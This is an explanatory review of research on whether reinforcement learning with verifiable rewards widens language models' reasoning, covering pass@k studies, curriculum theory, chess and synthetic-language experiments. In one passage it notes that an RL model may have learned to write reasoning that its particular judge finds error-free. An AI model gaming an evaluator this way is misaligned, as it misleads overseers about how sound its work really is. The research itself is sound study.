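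*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) finds a similar split for policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, the number of graded answers needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, and no other method can do much better. If the base model does no better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. For example, with 10 choices for each of 20 tokens, there are 10²⁰ possible answers. If a checker graded the answer after every token, the model could get each token right before moving on, and the search would take only about 10 × 20 = 200 checks.

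Both papers analyze simplified models in which only the last layer learns. Their lower bounds are worst-case, so they prove that some problems are this hard but not how common such problems are.

### Training the parts first

The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of steps because a reward for the whole answer requires every step to be right. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the base model gets each step right 5% of the time, independently. The probability of a fully correct solution is 0.05⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. If RL samples solutions in groups of 16, about one group in 200,000 would contain a success, so the model would learn almost nothing from RL on the whole problem.

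On an easier task that needs just one of the steps, 56% of groups contain a success. If RL on such tasks raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the probability of a whole solution becomes 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Improvements compound across steps just as errors do in LeCun's formula, (1 − ε)^T, so an 18-fold improvement in each of five steps produces a 1.9-million-fold improvement overall.

The final policy is still a reweighting of the base model, but RL on the whole problem would be very unlikely to find it. A penalty on KL divergence from the base model with β = 0.1 would also rule it out, because the best policy under that penalty solves the whole problem only 0.7% of the time. The gain therefore requires a weaker penalty, no penalty, or one that measures drift from a more recent model.

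The argument depends on easier tasks that reward individual steps. If every training problem needs all five steps, getting only the third one right earns no reward. The argument also depends on the steps transferring to longer problems. A model that learned a step on short problems has to perform it in the middle of a long one, starting from intermediate results it produced itself, so it faces the same distribution shift as in imitation learning.

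Partial transfer can be enough, however. If the model gets each step of the long problem right only half the time, it solves the whole problem 3% of the time. About 40% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success, so RL can continue on the full problem.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this argument. In its setting, the model has to apply an unknown rule T times and report the final state, as when adding up a list of numbers modulo 7. The base model has a reasonable chance of getting a short block of B steps right. If that chance is one half and the task has 20 blocks, the model completes the whole task about once in a million attempts.

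The algorithm cuts long problems of T steps into blocks of B steps, trains on the blocks, and chains the results together. It therefore needs coverage over only B steps instead of T, which is an exponentially weaker requirement. The remaining dependence on T is roughly linear.

Errors still add up when the blocks are joined, so a chain of L blocks can have up to L times the error of one block. To keep the total to at most one quarter, each block needs an error rate of at most 1/(4L). The algorithm achieves this by boosting, which trains several models, each concentrating on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their answers by vote. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026), the companion paper, shows that using a model's failures to choose among existing problems also makes learning more efficient.

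The proof requires exact versions of the two informal assumptions. The checker must be able to grade the state after any number of steps, and the current state must contain everything that matters for later steps. Language models often violate the second condition. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, only the running total mattered, yet earlier mistakes in the context made new ones more likely. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their setting excludes transformers that attend to the full history. Practical attempts have no such guarantee, though the 2026 paper *Composition-RL* reports gains from joining problems into progressively longer chains.

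Rewarding only the final answer is sometimes enough to teach a model the intermediate steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) shows that this depends on how much a correct intermediate step improves the chance of a correct final answer. If the advantage is clear, RLVR efficiently learns to combine the steps. Otherwise, training may settle on a worse method. In some cases, the quality of the base model determines which happens.

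Suppose a rough estimate gives the right answer 10% of the time, while the proper method does so only 2% of the time because the model still makes mistakes in the later steps. RL will reinforce the estimate first, and the model may abandon the proper method before learning to use it well.

### When checking is easier than producing

Coverage helps explain what RL requires, but not why RL should beat imitation when both start from the same data. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) describe a similar puzzle in RL from human preferences. Developers first train a reward model on people's choices between two answers, then train the policy to score well on it. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than those choices, and sampling from the policy adds none. Training the policy directly on the choices should therefore work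 at least as well.

Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same policy if the reward models and policies can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum. In practice, training a reward model and then using RL usually gives better results. The standard argument for interaction is that a learner can practice recovering from its mistakes. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to a language model that can't backtrack.

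Their explanation is that checking is often easier than producing. To judge routes through a maze, a reward model only needs to learn that good routes reach the exit without crossing a wall. To produce a route, a policy must choose the right turn in every cell. Limited data may be enough to learn the simple checker but not the complicated policy. RL then uses computation to turn the checker into a policy, and it needs to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple checker.

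They tested this on summarization with Pythia language models. Both routes started from the same SFT model and used the same preference data, optimizer and settings. In the on-policy version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the on-policy version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher.

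Nearly tripling the number of prompts for on-policy training barely helped, so the benefit doesn't seem to come just from having more self-generated data. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging a summary is simpler than writing one.

If the explanation is right, the advantage of on-policy training should disappear when producing a good output is as easy as checking one. Swamy and colleagues asked for two-word summaries, and the gain from on-policy training fell to at most about one point. In another test, they scored summaries by word overlap with a reference summary. Checking this score requires knowing the reference, and a policy that knew it could copy it. On-policy training gave no improvement in this test. Both results fit the prediction, but the tests also changed the task and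 the source of the preferences, and all the evidence comes from summarization.

RLVR has a further advantage that the puzzle leaves out, because its checker doesn't come from the training data. Running a program against unit tests, for example, can provide information that no demonstration contained. The amount of information depends on how often the model succeeds. A pass-or-fail result gives one bit when half of all attempts succeed, but only about 0.01 bits when one in a thousand does.

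## What repeated sampling from released models shows

Researchers can measure how RL changed a released model's coverage without training anything. They give the RL model and its base model the same problems, draw many answers from each, and compare pass@k as k grows. Yue and colleagues did this for more models and tasks than anyone before them, and concluded that current RLVR does not give a model reasoning abilities beyond those of its base model.

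That claim shaped the later debate. Subsequent work has mostly confirmed the measurement behind it for small models on mathematics, but has found exceptions in coding, in some puzzles and, with weaker evidence, in tool use. It has also shown that the measurement supports a narrower conclusion than the one Yue and colleagues drew.

### The experiment

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, all pre-trained with no SFT. The RL versions came from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, which ran GRPO on school and competition problems and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues also added Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RL models with strong results on AIME, a hard US school contest. DAPO is a variant of GRPO. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024.

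They also tested two coding models and one that answers mathematics questions about images. The "base model" for each had already been through instruction tuning or SFT on another model's reasoning, because developers seldom run RL on a purely pre-trained model in these areas.

Yue and colleagues sampled both models in each pair at a temperature of 0.6, which favors likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which drops the least likely ones. In most tests, answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long. They drew 128 or 1,024 answers per problem, depending on the mathematics benchmark. The base model got the same prompt as the RL model, with no worked examples.

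The RL models scored higher when given a single attempt per question, but the base models caught up and usually went ahead as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts per question. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO-32B scored nearly 30 points higher than their base models on one attempt, but the base models overtook them with more attempts. Coding and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

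The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a stretch of a coding benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the RL model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

### Why the curves cross

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance on every problem in a benchmark. RL produces a model that succeeds 90% of the time on six problems in ten and never on the other four. The scores are then:

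| Attempts (k) | Base model: 1 − 0.95^k | RL model: 0.6 × (1 − 0.1^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 4 | 19% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |
| 256 | over 99.99% | 60% |

The curves cross near k = 18. The RL model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve four problems in ten. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this on Minerva, where RL increased both the number of problems the 7B model nearly always solved and the number it never solved.

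A flat curve doesn't prove that the RL model can never solve the lost problems. If the model kept a 0.1% chance on each of them, its score at k = 256 would be 69%, and with enough attempts it would approach 100%. The curve also averages over problems, so it can hide gains on some problems when losses on others outweigh them. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, bounds how many times two such curves can cross, based on how RL shifts the success rates on individual problems.

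### Six algorithms, nearly the same ceiling

The released models differed in data and training recipe, so Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of six RL algorithms on the same 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. They tested the resulting models on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Omni-MATH test, k = 1 | Omni-MATH test, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
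|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

The choice of RL algorithm made little difference. On the Omni-MATH test, every RL model's single-attempt score was at least 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts, so RL had made the model reliable on only some of the problems the base model could solve with repeated attempts.

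These runs give weaker support to the claim that RL narrows what a model can solve, because the base model roughly caught up with the RL models without clearly overtaking them. At k = 256, all six RL models scored within about two points of the base model on Omni-MATH, three of them slightly above it, and all six scored above it on MATH500.

Longer training did clearly reduce coverage on the test problems. Between steps 150 and 450 of the GRPO run, pass@256 on those problems fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. The single-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the 2,000 training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the test problems, so much of the later improvement was specific to the training problems.

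Less varied output explains only part of the RL model's loss in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A mathematics checker checks only the final answer, and AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting the right answer at least once. Some of the base model's success at high k could therefore be luck.

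Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind correct answers on the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On the grade-school set, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model then had a sound solution for five of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL model for four of six. The base model can therefore reason its way to rare successes, but six contest problems are too few to estimate how often it does.

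*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks reasoning on a larger scale. Its version of pass@k counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution three times, and the paper reports results under strict, majority and lenient rules for combining the verdicts.

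When only final answers were scored, the base model Qwen2.5-32B again caught up with DAPO-32B, the RL model trained from it. DAPO-32B stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024 when the reasoning also had to be correct. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended. In one rejected solution, the base model assumed that a rhombus was a square and put its center in the wrong place, but still reached the correct answer, 480.

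This is good evidence that luck inflates base models' scores on AIME, but the size of the effect is less clear because the judge may be biased toward the RL model's writing style. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the RL model may have learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no errors, though they read some of the rejected solutions themselves and agreed with the judge. The result is also limited to AIME. On MATH500 and another set of contest problems, the base model caught up even when the judge checked its reasoning. On Minerva, RL brought no improvement, perhaps because DAPO's training problems all had whole-number answers.

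They also explain how rewarding only correct final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and the model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts. The average reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation 0.44. In a large GRPO group, a sound attempt then gets an average advantage of about +1.46 and a flawed one about −0.36, so sound reasoning becomes more common. Training stops favoring sound reasoning once every answer in the group is right. In their own DAPO run, the model came to answer most training questions correctly every time, but the judge still found errors in about 30% of the solutions to a typical question of this kind.

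Programs are much harder to get right by luck because they have to pass a set of tests. On recent coding problems, Wen and colleagues found that two 7B RL models mostly stayed ahead of their shared starting model up to k = 1,024. At high k, one of them, Skywork-OR1, led only on the medium and hard problems. A Skywork model trained for mathematics showed no such lead on AIME, even when the reasoning was checked. So luck can't fully explain why the curves cross, and RL can widen coverage in one subject while leaving it unchanged in another.

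### The perplexity test

Yue and colleagues went beyond counting solved problems. They also claimed that the RL models' solutions were already present in the base model's distribution. To test this they used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For an answer of T tokens, it is

exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)/T)

where p_t is the probability the model gives to token t. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of each token as it would be of a coin toss.

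One study drew 16 answers from the 7B base model and 16 from its RL-trained version on each of two AIME problems. The base model predicted the RL answers about as well as the more predictable of its own, so RL training had evidently not produced a new style of reasoning.

Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity detects rare insights poorly. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability. That token makes the whole solution a million times rarer but raises its perplexity by only 1.4%. A solution can therefore have ordinary perplexity and still be too rare to appear in any realistic number of samples.

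### Distillation widens coverage

Imitating a stronger model had a different effect. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved clearly more problems than the original at every k, probably because DeepSeek-R1 supplied solutions that the original would almost never have sampled.

The comparison doesn't control for differences in data between the two methods. DeepSeek-R1 had also been trained with large-scale RL, so some of its student's gains may have come from RL on a much bigger model. In a similar test, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B by SFT on solutions written by DAPO-32B, and the resulting model nearly matched DAPO-32B's scores.

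Wu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and with DAPO on the same problems. At 256 attempts, SFT matched or beat the base model on all six benchmarks, while DAPO fell below the base model on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with a single attempt and SFT scored 36.0%, but with 256 attempts SFT reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. SFT also had example solutions to learn from, so the two methods still did not train on the same information.

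### Longer and broader training

The RL runs that Yue and colleagues examined were mostly short and confined to one subject. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in 2025 that such runs end before real exploration begins. In their ProRL project, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more kinds of tasks. They used a KL penalty and regularly reset the reference model to keep training stable. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team saw new reasoning patterns emerge but acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

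Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested its models with far more samples, drawing 4,096 or 8,192 per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 per puzzle. Across 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. When success is rare, some questions will switch in both directions by chance, but chance wouldn't produce a split that uneven.

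Some of the gains look real. On three kinds of puzzle, including one graph-coloring task, the first ProRL model stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of samples tried. On other puzzles, the starting model overtook it. When counting animals' legs, for example, the ProRL model was right 28% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% of the questions and the starting model solved 40%. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits ProRL's argument that RL has more to add where the starting model has had less training.

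In the same study, losses exceeded gains for every model tested, but larger models lost less. A 14B model gained 8 questions and lost 23 out of almost 3,000.

Some of the disagreement may come from testing models at different points in training. *Ring-Zero*, a July 2026 report on RL applied directly to a trillion-parameter base model, found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. In a smaller run, Wu and colleagues saw pass@256 on two hard benchmarks rise above its starting value at some checkpoints but end below it, so testing only the final model would have missed the gain.

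*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a falling average is compatible with real gains. It tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts as the model went through RL. A fair number became solvable, but a growing number of other problems stopped being solvable.

That test needs a control, because some problems would appear to become solvable if the researchers just sampled the base model again. A problem with a 0.2% success rate, for example, has a 60% chance of yielding no solution in one set of 256 attempts and a 40% chance of yielding at least one in the next set. A second experiment in the paper avoids this difficulty. Training only on problems from the hardest group, those with no success in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

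### Agents that search

In each test so far, the model received one question and gave one answer. Some tasks need an agent that can act on what it finds. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to look up who directed the film before it can search for that person's nationality.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) introduced PASS@(k,T) for such tasks. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each is limited to T rounds of interaction. They trained one copy of a 7B Qwen model with GRPO on 200 questions that required searching a small set of paragraphs, and another by SFT on expert searches for the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt where the agent could search.

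| Problems | Base | SFT | RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the usual pattern reversed. The base model was slightly ahead on a single attempt, by 36.3% to 33.5%, and the RL model led from about k = 4. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL taught the agent to solve problems that the base model couldn't solve with any number of attempts.

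Their data can't establish that, because 64 attempts would miss about half of the problems that the base model solves 1% of the time. The sample is also small. If each of the six changes on dependent searches were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search gives ten gains and two losses. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so there is probably some effect.

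The cause also seems to differ from the one that motivated the study. The RL agent didn't benefit from longer chains of searches, since both it and the base model leveled off at two rounds. Zhai and colleagues describe the change as reweighting, in which RL favors strategies the base model already used.

The evidence is stronger for the comparison with SFT. On dependent searches, the RL model solved nine problems that the SFT model missed, and the SFT model solved one that the RL model missed. In 64 attempts at a problem, the base model produced about 40 different sequences of searches on average, the RL model 45 and the SFT model 15. The effect of imitation on coverage depends on what the model imitates. Imitation widened coverage when the student learned from DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, but here training on 200 stereotyped demonstrations narrowed it.

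### Is the loss a flaw in the algorithm?

Trained models lose coverage that the ideal policy under a KL penalty would keep. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) calls this loss "pass@k inversion" and attributes it to problems the base model solves about 0.2% to 10% of the time. When a group of samples for one of these problems contains no correct answer, it gives no training signal. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the shared weights, so the model can lose the rare solution before training reinforces it.

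The proposed fix draws eight answers per problem from the frozen base model. If at least one is correct, GRPO proceeds as usual. If none is, training only keeps the model close to the base model on that problem. Over three runs on Omni-MATH, this raised pass@256 from 68.3% under plain GRPO to 73.0%, above the base model's 69.1%. It also raised pass@1.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the results need replication. The base model's scores and those of the first GRPO run match Yue and colleagues' published figures to the decimal, although the training schedules differ. Zhou also reports an average of 654 lost problems in the vulnerable group but only 201 overall. These figures can't both be right if they describe the same set.

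Another approach leaves out the positive half of the update. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) trained a model only on answers that scored below their group's average. The model's improvement was competitive with other methods, and it kept most of the base model's variety because training did not push it towards the solutions it already found most often.

A developer can also train for pass@k itself. The slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k is k(1 − p)^(k−1), which is how fast pass@k rises as p increases. With k = 8, the slope is 5.6 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time, so training concentrates on hard problems. Because all problems share the same weights, updates that help some prompts can hurt others. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026) cites work by Barakat and colleagues showing that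 training for pass@k can lower pass@1 for this reason.

If changes like these hold up, the narrowing comes from common RLVR recipes rather than from reward learning itself. Preserving the base model's coverage still achieves less than extending it.

### What the comparison can establish

Results of this kind depend on k, the number of samples per problem. If a model fails a problem 1,024 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate on that problem is below about 0.3%.

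Success at a very high k may also have little practical value. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on their own correct answers to problems that the models failed at first but solved within eight samples. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's single-attempt accuracy on a logic test from 50.3% to 62.6% without RL. The benefit came from problems solved in the first few samples, while problems that needed more samples added nothing overall.

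The base model also needs a fair prompt, because it may be able to solve a problem but not present the answer in a form the checker accepts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that most of the improvement from a short RL run was in formatting, though a longer run also brought a modest gain in reasoning. It then examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5B model got right after RL but had got wrong before it when always picking the most likely token. With sampling, the model before RL solved these problems 23.5% of the time on a single attempt and solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues probably understated their base models' ability by leaving out worked examples, which makes those models' success at high k more convincing but exaggerates how much reasoning RL added at k = 1.

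The hardest condition to meet is a base model that was not trained on reasoning data. ProRL and the coding models that Wen and colleagues tested all started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Even a model with no SFT may have been trained on worked solutions or the benchmark problems during pre-training. Wen and colleagues suspect this happened with Qwen2.5 and the problems in the older contest sets. When such a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, nobody outside the company that trained it can tell whether it worked out the answer or recalled it from training. To find out whether RL can teach something that earlier training left out, researchers have to control the earlier training.

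## What training experiments with controlled data show

Researchers who control a model's training data before RL can attribute any new ability to RL. Some train a small model from scratch on data they know completely. Others take an existing language model and invent a task that can't have been in its pre-training data, such as predicting the output of a function called func_16. They leave an ability out of the earlier training, run RL, and check whether the model acquires it.

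Inventing a task gives looser control over what a language model has already been trained on. Its pretraining data doesn't include func_16 but does include plenty of code in which one function calls another.

### Chess models with a known history

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models from scratch in ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They used up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens from a vocabulary of 81, so the models learn only chess.

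The next stage was SFT on 33,000 puzzles. The "reasoning" in each example lists possible continuations, written as moves and proposed by one of the pre-trained models, and then gives the best of them. For larger models, this led to higher pass@16 than SFT on the bare solutions, especially on hard puzzles, but lower pass@1. Imitating varied reasoning therefore widened coverage before RL began.

The RL stage used GRPO on 62,300 puzzles, with eight answers per puzzle. An answer earned a reward of 1 if every move in it matched the solution, and 0 otherwise. Shen and colleagues tested the models on 1,480 other puzzles in five bands of difficulty. The pre-training data excluded every game that passed through a position in any of the puzzles, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers.

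### Pre-training loss predicts the score after RL

Shen and colleagues ran RL from 36 checkpoints of four model sizes. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the pass@1 score after RL closely followed this law:

score = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

L is the model's pre-training loss, measured on games it hasn't seen. N is its number of parameters, D the number of pre-training tokens, and C the number of arithmetic operations used for RL. The first term, f(L), is the score after 10²⁰ operations of RL, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

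The fitted curve for the first term is

f(L) = 0.031 + 130 e^(−12.85 L)

Lowering the pre-training loss from 0.55 to 0.50 thus raises the predicted score from 14% to 24%. The second term depends mainly on the amount of pre-training data and less on model size. Pre-training on ten times as many tokens adds 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL computation.

When Shen and colleagues left a run out of the fit and predicted its score from its model size and token count, the typical error was about 2 points. The error rose to about 5 points when they left out all runs of the largest model, so predictions for still larger models deserve caution. The law also applies only to the part of training when scores are still rising. Within that range, the best share of total computation to use for RL grew as total computation increased, from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter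 model to 28% for the 680-million-parameter model.

Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern with text. They took a 1-billion-parameter language model at 14 points in its pre-training on mathematical text, between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and gave each version the same SFT and RL. Versions with more pre-training improved faster during RL and scored higher after it.

Both sides of the dispute would predict this law, so it doesn't settle what RL adds. A better starting model has more good answers for RL to make reliable, and better skills that RL could use to build something new.

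RL clearly raised pass@16 in the 20-million-parameter model. In the larger models, pass@16 stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly, and extra pre-training often raised it more than RL did with the same amount of computation. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in released models, but here the researchers knew the models' entire training history.

### What RL did to individual moves

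To investigate the flat average, Shen and colleagues compared the probability that one 50-million-parameter model gave each legal move before and after up to 750 steps of RL. Since the model reasons before it moves, they averaged each probability over 128 samples of its reasoning.

If RL only sharpened the model uniformly, it would raise every move's probability to the same power and then rescale. A power of 2, for instance, would change the ratio between moves at 60% and 30% from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1. The best-fitting single power was 1.35, but it accounted for only 17% of the difference RL made, and the best power varied widely from one position to the next.

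Three kinds of change stood out:

- **Strengthening a favored correct move.** The correct move was already among the model's top three, and RL made it likelier. This was the main change on easy puzzles.
- **Raising an unlikely correct move.** The correct move had a probability below 5% and was outside the top three, and RL brought it in. This became more common as puzzles got harder.
- **Strengthening a wrong move.** The correct move stayed outside the top three while the model's favorite wrong move gained probability. This also became more common on harder puzzles.

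On one very hard puzzle, the pre-trained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move and almost none on the right one. RL made the right move the most probable, but a different wrong move also kept a lot of probability. Shen and colleagues think such mixed effects explain why pass@16 hardly changed.

A model can find a single move with 5% probability by sampling repeatedly, but most puzzles need several correct moves in a row. If a solution has three moves and the model gives each of them 4%, it finds the whole solution about once in 15,600 attempts. Raising the probability of unlikely moves could therefore let the model solve puzzles it almost never solved before. The flat pass@16 curves suggest that in the larger models this didn't happen often enough to outweigh the losses.

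RL also made the models consider more candidate moves but did not make them look further ahead. They still had trouble finding lines longer than five moves, where an ability to handle long tasks would show.

### Shortcuts in an invented language

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found a much larger effect in a simpler setting. They created an artificial language of rewriting rules, such as "b becomes dff", and pre-trained a transformer from scratch on chains of single rule applications, forwards and backwards. In RL, the model had to reduce a long string to the single symbol it was generated from. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol.

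The model had 256 tokens to solve each problem. At difficulty level 1, the shortest solution that applies one rule at a time just fits. Each further level adds a step, so such solutions exceed the limit from level 2 on. RL trained the model on levels 1 to 3, and the test went up to level 5, with 16 problems per level.

In 1,024 attempts per problem, the pre-trained model solved 10 of the 16 problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After RL, the model could reliably solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts. Those problems therefore meet the definition of "newly within reach" with 1,024 samples.

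The trained model had learned to merge several steps into one, producing shortcuts that had never appeared as single steps in pre-training. For example, if "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", it can go straight from "bae" to "a". Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, so they could check each step, and they found that most of these shortcuts were valid.

The pre-trained model failed at the hard levels largely because its method didn't fit into 256 tokens, and it might have solved many of the same problems with a higher limit. RL taught it a more compact procedure built from rules it already knew. This expanded what the model could do within that limit, but it is a smaller gain than learning new rules would be.

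Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and trains the model on the rest by SFT. The model improved faster at first and then stalled. It also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

GRPO's advantages explain the difference. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct, and some feature, such as a particular shortcut, occurs in k₁ of the correct answers and k₀ of the wrong ones. Each correct answer's advantage is proportional to 1/n and each wrong answer's to −1/(G − n), so the total push on the feature is proportional to

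k₁/n − k₀/(G − n)

If four answers in a group of 16 are correct, an invalid shortcut might appear in two of those four and in nine of the 12 wrong ones. The shortcut's rate among correct answers minus its rate among wrong answers is then 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the shortcut rarer. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the four correct answers, so the model learns to copy the shortcut from two of them.

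The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, when it simplified logic circuits. After RL, 16 attempts were enough to find compact solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024.

### Can RL teach a model to combine skills?

If a model knows two skills separately, applying one to the output of the other might count as a new ability. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using 25 functions with meaningless names that transform strings of letters, for example by removing the vowels or repeating each character. In the first stage, Llama 3.1 8B learned each function separately by SFT. In the second stage, it had to predict the output of nested functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), without seeing their definitions.

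The second stage used combinations of some of the functions, and the test used combinations of the others. The table gives accuracy on the test.

| Second-stage training | Two functions (%) | Three functions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25 | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| RL on pairs | 64 | 27 |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two. The test functions had never appeared in its training pairs, so the model had evidently learned something general about nesting.

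As the number of attempts grew, the starting model caught up with the RL-trained models on problems with one or two functions, as in Yue and colleagues' tests, but fell further behind on harder problems. With five functions, a model trained by RL on both single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points on a single attempt and by about 25 points with around 1,000 attempts. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such gains because they used benchmarks on which the base model already did well given enough attempts.

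The skill partly carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown by SFT solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After RL on nested string functions, with no RL on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model without the Countdown basics did not improve after the same RL.

It is unclear how new the ability was. Before RL on nested pairs, more than half of the model's failures on three nested functions came from ignoring the nesting entirely. Llama's pre-training data surely included nested function calls, but the first stage of the experiment then trained it only on single functions, which may have taught it to look for just one. RL may have partly undone that habit. Still, the comparison with rejection fine-tuning shows that training on correct answers to nested problems wasn't enough by itself.

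### A study in which RL didn't teach combination

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their task was arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 10, with a random symbol replacing each number. The model had to find either the result of a series of operations or, given the result, the starting number. It could work forwards through the operations, which suits the first kind of problem, or backwards, which suits the second.

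They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B one or both methods by SFT on problems with two to five steps, then ran RL. This table gives single-attempt accuracy, in percent, on problems with six to nine steps.

| Methods in the SFT data | Before RL | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forwards only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

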